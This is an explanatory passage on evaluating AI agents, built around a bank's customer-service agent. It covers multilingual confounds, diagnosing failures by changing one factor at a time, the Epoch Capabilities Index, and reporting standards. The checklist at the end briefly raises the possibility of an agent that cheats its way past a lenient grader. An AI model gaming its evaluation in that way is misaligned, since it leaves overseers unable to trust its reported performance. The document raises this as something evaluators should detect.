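In a trajectory, an agent's poor command of a language can look like a different weakness, such as poor tool use. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) paired runs in other languages with English runs of the same scenarios. In the other languages, all three agents used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to make changes. Their most typical failure was making the wrong number of calls that change something, which at a bank could mean refunding a fee twice or not at all. *BabelArena* (2026), with 699 tasks in 23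 languages, also found that tool-use and control-flow errors made up a larger share of failures in languages with little available text. An annotator who saw only trajectories in Icelandic, for example, might tell the developer to improve tool calling even if the underlying problem was the agent's Icelandic.

One reason may be that agents often work through English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied eight models in 41 languages. Agents used a translation tool more than any other tool, and about 99% of their reasoning was in unaccented Latin characters, even when the input was in the script used for Hindi. An agent can therefore mistranslate a request and then reason correctly from the mistranslation.

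The language comparison is fair only if the translated task still works. In one example from *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), the correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub. The scoring program can fail too. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* traced one model's apparent multilingual failure to a single rule in the software that extracted its actions. Token limits are another possible cause, because agents in *BabelArena* used up to about twice as much input in low-resource languages as in English.

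It also helps to change the language of one part of the task at a time. *SEATauBench* (2026) changed only the language of some tool descriptions, which lowered the average success rate from 68% with English descriptions to 55% with five languages. If the bank translated the customer's messages, the rules and the tool descriptions at once, it couldn't tell which had caused a drop.

### From a failed task to a probable cause

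The bank should check the test itself first. A failure is not evidence about the agent if a known solution also fails, the simulated customer broke its instructions, or the text search finds a harness fault.

Next, it should run the unchanged task about ten times. If the agent properly succeeds even a few times, it doesn't completely lack any required ability, so the problem is reliability. Ten failures in a row rule out bad luck for an agent that usually succeeds, but the success rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agent with that rate would fail all ten runs about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

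Then it can change one thing at a time and compare the success rate with that of the unchanged runs:

| Change | If success barely rises | If success rises clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Put the request in English | Weak Icelandic alone doesn't explain the failure | The agent has the banking skills, at least in English |
| Supply the documents it needs | Poor searching alone doesn't explain it | It can apply the rules once it has them |
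| Supply a correct plan | Poor planning alone doesn't explain it | It can carry out the steps, so tool calling isn't the obstacle |
| Correct the suspect action and replay | That action alone doesn't explain it | The agent can handle everything that comes after |

Testing each change alone can miss the cause of a failure when an agent has two faults. If the agent searches badly and plans badly, it may not improve until it receives both the documents and the plan. When no single change works, the bank should try them in pairs.

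Finally, the bank should stop the agent just before the bad decision and ask it what the rules require. A right answer shows that the agent knows the rule and suggests that it doesn't use what it knows. Wrong answers to several wordings of the question suggest that it lacks the knowledge or can't apply it.

Suppose the agent keeps refunding three fees when the rules allow two. It succeeds in one of ten runs with the task unchanged, one of ten with the task in English, two of ten when given the right documents, and nine of ten when given a plan that includes checking the limit before paying. It also states the limit correctly every time it is asked. Language, searching and ignorance of the rule are therefore unlikely explanations, and the agent probably fails because it doesn't check the limit unless prompted. A smaller improvement would need more runs to confirm, since a rise from one success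 to four would happen by luck about 15% of the time. The bank could add the check to the agent's instructions or have the refund tool reject a third fee. It should then test the change on refund requests not used in the diagnosis, because a fix for one task may not help with others.

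## Reporting results from several stages

By the time the bank has diagnosed its agent's failures, it has dozens of scores for each model. It can report them as a profile, with one score per ability, or combine them into an index, a single number for each model. A profile is better for deciding whether a model suits a particular job, because the job may depend heavily on one ability. An index makes ranking easier, and some indexes can compare models evaluated on different tests.

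The simplest index is a weighted average, with weights that somebody has to choose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes of this kind for single professions, such as law or finance, each with its own weights. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI instead uses the scores themselves to calculate how much each benchmark should count.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

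The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Land and Bikel applied it to single questions in their search for wrong answer keys, whereas the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

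Here is an invented example with two models and three tests whose difficulties and slopes are already known:

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 130 | 0.1 | 73% | Not run |
| Science questions | 140 | 0.1 | 50% | 73% |
| Agent tasks | 155 | 0.2 | Not run | 27% |

Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a score p implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

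X's 73% in mathematics implies a capability of 130 + 0.99/0.1, or about 140, and its 50% in science also implies 140. Both of Y's scores imply 150. Y therefore has the higher capability, although its average score is lower, 50% against 62%, because it took a much harder test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for X on the agent tasks and about 88% for Y in mathematics.

Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. This requires many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version of the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information.

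The index also includes a 90% interval for each model's score. In Epoch AI's figures for models up to August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). These intervals overlap so much that the order of the three models could easily be wrong.

### What one number captures and loses

An index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2019 model scores lower than a 2025 model on almost any benchmark. The index still predicts more than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation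 in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks.

The number doesn't show where a model departs from the general pattern. Suppose model X now takes the agent tasks and scores 20%, four times the predicted 5%. Refitting its capability by least squares raises it from 140 to about 142, but the formula predicts a score of only 7% for a model at 142. Anyone who saw only the 142 would badly underestimate X as an agent. Real models depart from the pattern too. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

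An index loses more information when the scores reflect more separate abilities. Researchers look for a few hidden factors that could explain why scores rise and fall together, and the number they find varies widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component explains only about half. A second component, of borderline significance, separates models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and mathematics, and the five models furthest towards the agent end are all Claude models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) settled on four skills.

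These results differ partly because the studies used different models and benchmarks, and partly because statisticians have several rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The answer may also be changing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last period contains only four models, so this is at most weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised.

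In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether extra factors improve predictions, using data from 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including a banking test from the τ-Bench family. By the usual rule, one factor was enough. Zhu then hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With linear methods, which fitted best, three factors explained about 4 percentage points more of the variance in scores than one factor did (95% interval 2 to 5.5). With decision-tree methods, one factor did better than three. A single number therefore seems to miss something real but small, at least on average across models.

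That average is less reassuring for a bank choosing between models released this autumn. Zhu also found that release date accounts for half of the variation in the main factor. Much of the difference in index scores therefore reflects newer models being better than older ones, which doesn't help the bank choose between equally new models.

Averaging can also hide a failure at something the job requires. A model that writes beautifully but skips identity checks can have the same average as one that does both adequately, but only the second can work for a bank. A compromise is to report a few indexes, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI scales all these indexes to rise at the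 same overall pace, so they can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

### Whether the points mean anything

One objection to the ECI is that its units have no fixed meaning. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore had to pick a scale, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5 was at 2.65. The 15% difference between 130 and 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

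The spacing of the points is a harder problem. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as a gain of ten points, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. The two gains are equal only because the formula uses a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and make one gain larger than the other.

Epoch AI agrees that a single index value is meaningless, but says that differences between models are meaningful. It also converts index values back into expected benchmark scores, and notes that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. This is a good defence of using the index to predict scores. In the example, raising capability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on the science test from 50% to 73%, whatever the units.

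The reply is weaker when people use the index to measure the pace of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Whether that means progress became more than twice as fast depends on how the index spaces its points. The bank can avoid the problem by quoting expected scores instead of points.

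### What a reader needs to know

Readers can't interpret a profile or an index without knowing how the bank ran the tests. Evaluators often leave this out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the eight agent benchmark papers it audited reported what the model runs cost, and that seven described the harness only in part. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models. Reporting standards exist, but according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), compliance is voluntary, uneven and largely unaudited.

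The names of models and indexes can be ambiguous. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts about four points apart on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic, in its own version of the index, at first gave the value of 130 to the wrong one. Anthropic's version also includes internal benchmarks that Epoch AI's doesn't.

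The table lists the details that a staged report needs, with invented entries for a bank that tested three models, A, B and C, as its customer agent.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it | The bank's entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Models with the same name can differ | Full name and release date of A, B and C, all at medium reasoning effort |
| Harness | The score belongs to the model and harness together | The bank's own chat software, version 2.3 |
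| Tools | A tool can replace an ability | Nine tools, including policy search and a calculator |
| Budgets | A different limit can change the ranking | 60,000 tokens and 40 tool calls per request |
| Repeats | A single run can't reveal erratic behaviour | Four runs of each request |
| Error bars | A small lead may be luck | 95% ranges, with the four runs of a request counted as one unit |
| Items excluded | Exclusions can favour one model | 12 of 312 requests, because a known solution failed; the bank also repeated 8 of A's runs and 6 of B's because the simulated customer broke its instructions |
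| Tests skipped | An untested model might have done better | All later tests for C, which scored below the 80% pass mark on refund rules |

The bank counts the four runs of each request as one unit because they tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the 1,200 runs as separate requests would make the error bars too narrow.

The report should also define success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separating what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what it did within the rules and what someone verified from outside. In this example, the bank counts a request as resolved only if the final database is correct and the agent took the steps in the required order.

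### An illustrative report for the bank

All the results in this table are invented.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a customer's message (200 questions) | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Applying a refund rule (400 questions) | 93% | 87% | 71% |
| Making the right tool call (300 items) | 95% | 96% | Not run |
| Correcting a planted mistake (100 transcripts) | 58% | 81% | Not run |
| Resolving a whole request (300 requests, four runs each) | 78% (74–82%) | 88% (85–91%) | Not run |
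| Resolving it in all four runs | 61% | 79% | Not run |
| Wrong payments in 1,200 runs | 9 | 2 | Not run |
| Cost per request | $0.21 | $0.16 | Not run |

A did better on both single-exchange tests. Its six-point lead on refund rules is probably real, with a 95% range of about 2 to 10 points. But B is the better agent for this job. Its resolution rate on the same requests was 10 points higher, with a range of 6 to 14, and it cost less. Averaging the two single-exchange scores and the whole-task score would put B at 90.3 and A at 89.3, which would almost hide B's lead on the whole task, the difference that matters most.

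B's results still don't support the bank's claim of at least 90% of requests resolved and fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000 cases. Its range for resolved requests extends down to 85%, and it made one wrong payment per 600 cases. The bank can choose B over A, but it shouldn't yet let B work without an employee checking each case.

The evidence that B makes fewer wrong payments is weaker. If the two models were equally likely to make them, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen about 7% of the time.

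A trails B by the most in correcting its mistakes, which may explain why it fails. The bank would have to replay some of A's failed requests to establish this.

The results also don't show that C is a worse agent than B. C failed the gate, which tests refund rules. A beat B on that same test but then did worse than B on whole requests. That reversal is a good reason to doubt the gate, and the bank could check it by giving C the whole-task test once. Until then, the bank should describe B as the better of the two models it tested in full.

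### Judging someone else's report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, gives a report 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet. A bank reading a supplier's report could grade the answers to these questions the same way.

| Question | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|
| What did the evaluator set out to show before seeing the results? | A claim that someone chose to fit the scores |
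| Did every model have the same harness, tools and budget? | A lead that came from a better set-up or more computing power |
| Is the lead larger than its error, counting tasks instead of runs? | A ranking that depends on luck |
| Does a blank mean a failure, an exclusion or a test that nobody ran? | A "best model" that beat only the models that got through a gate |
| Did anyone read the runs that passed? | A lenient grader or an agent that cheated |
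| Can a high score on one ability make up for failing a required one? | An average that hides a reason to reject the model |
| Is the index compared with a benchmark that went into it? | Circular evidence that the index predicts performance |
| Did the evaluator change something and rerun the task before naming a cause? | A correlation presented as a diagnosis |
| Do the test cases come from the reader's own kind of work? | A result that may not carry over to the reader's job |
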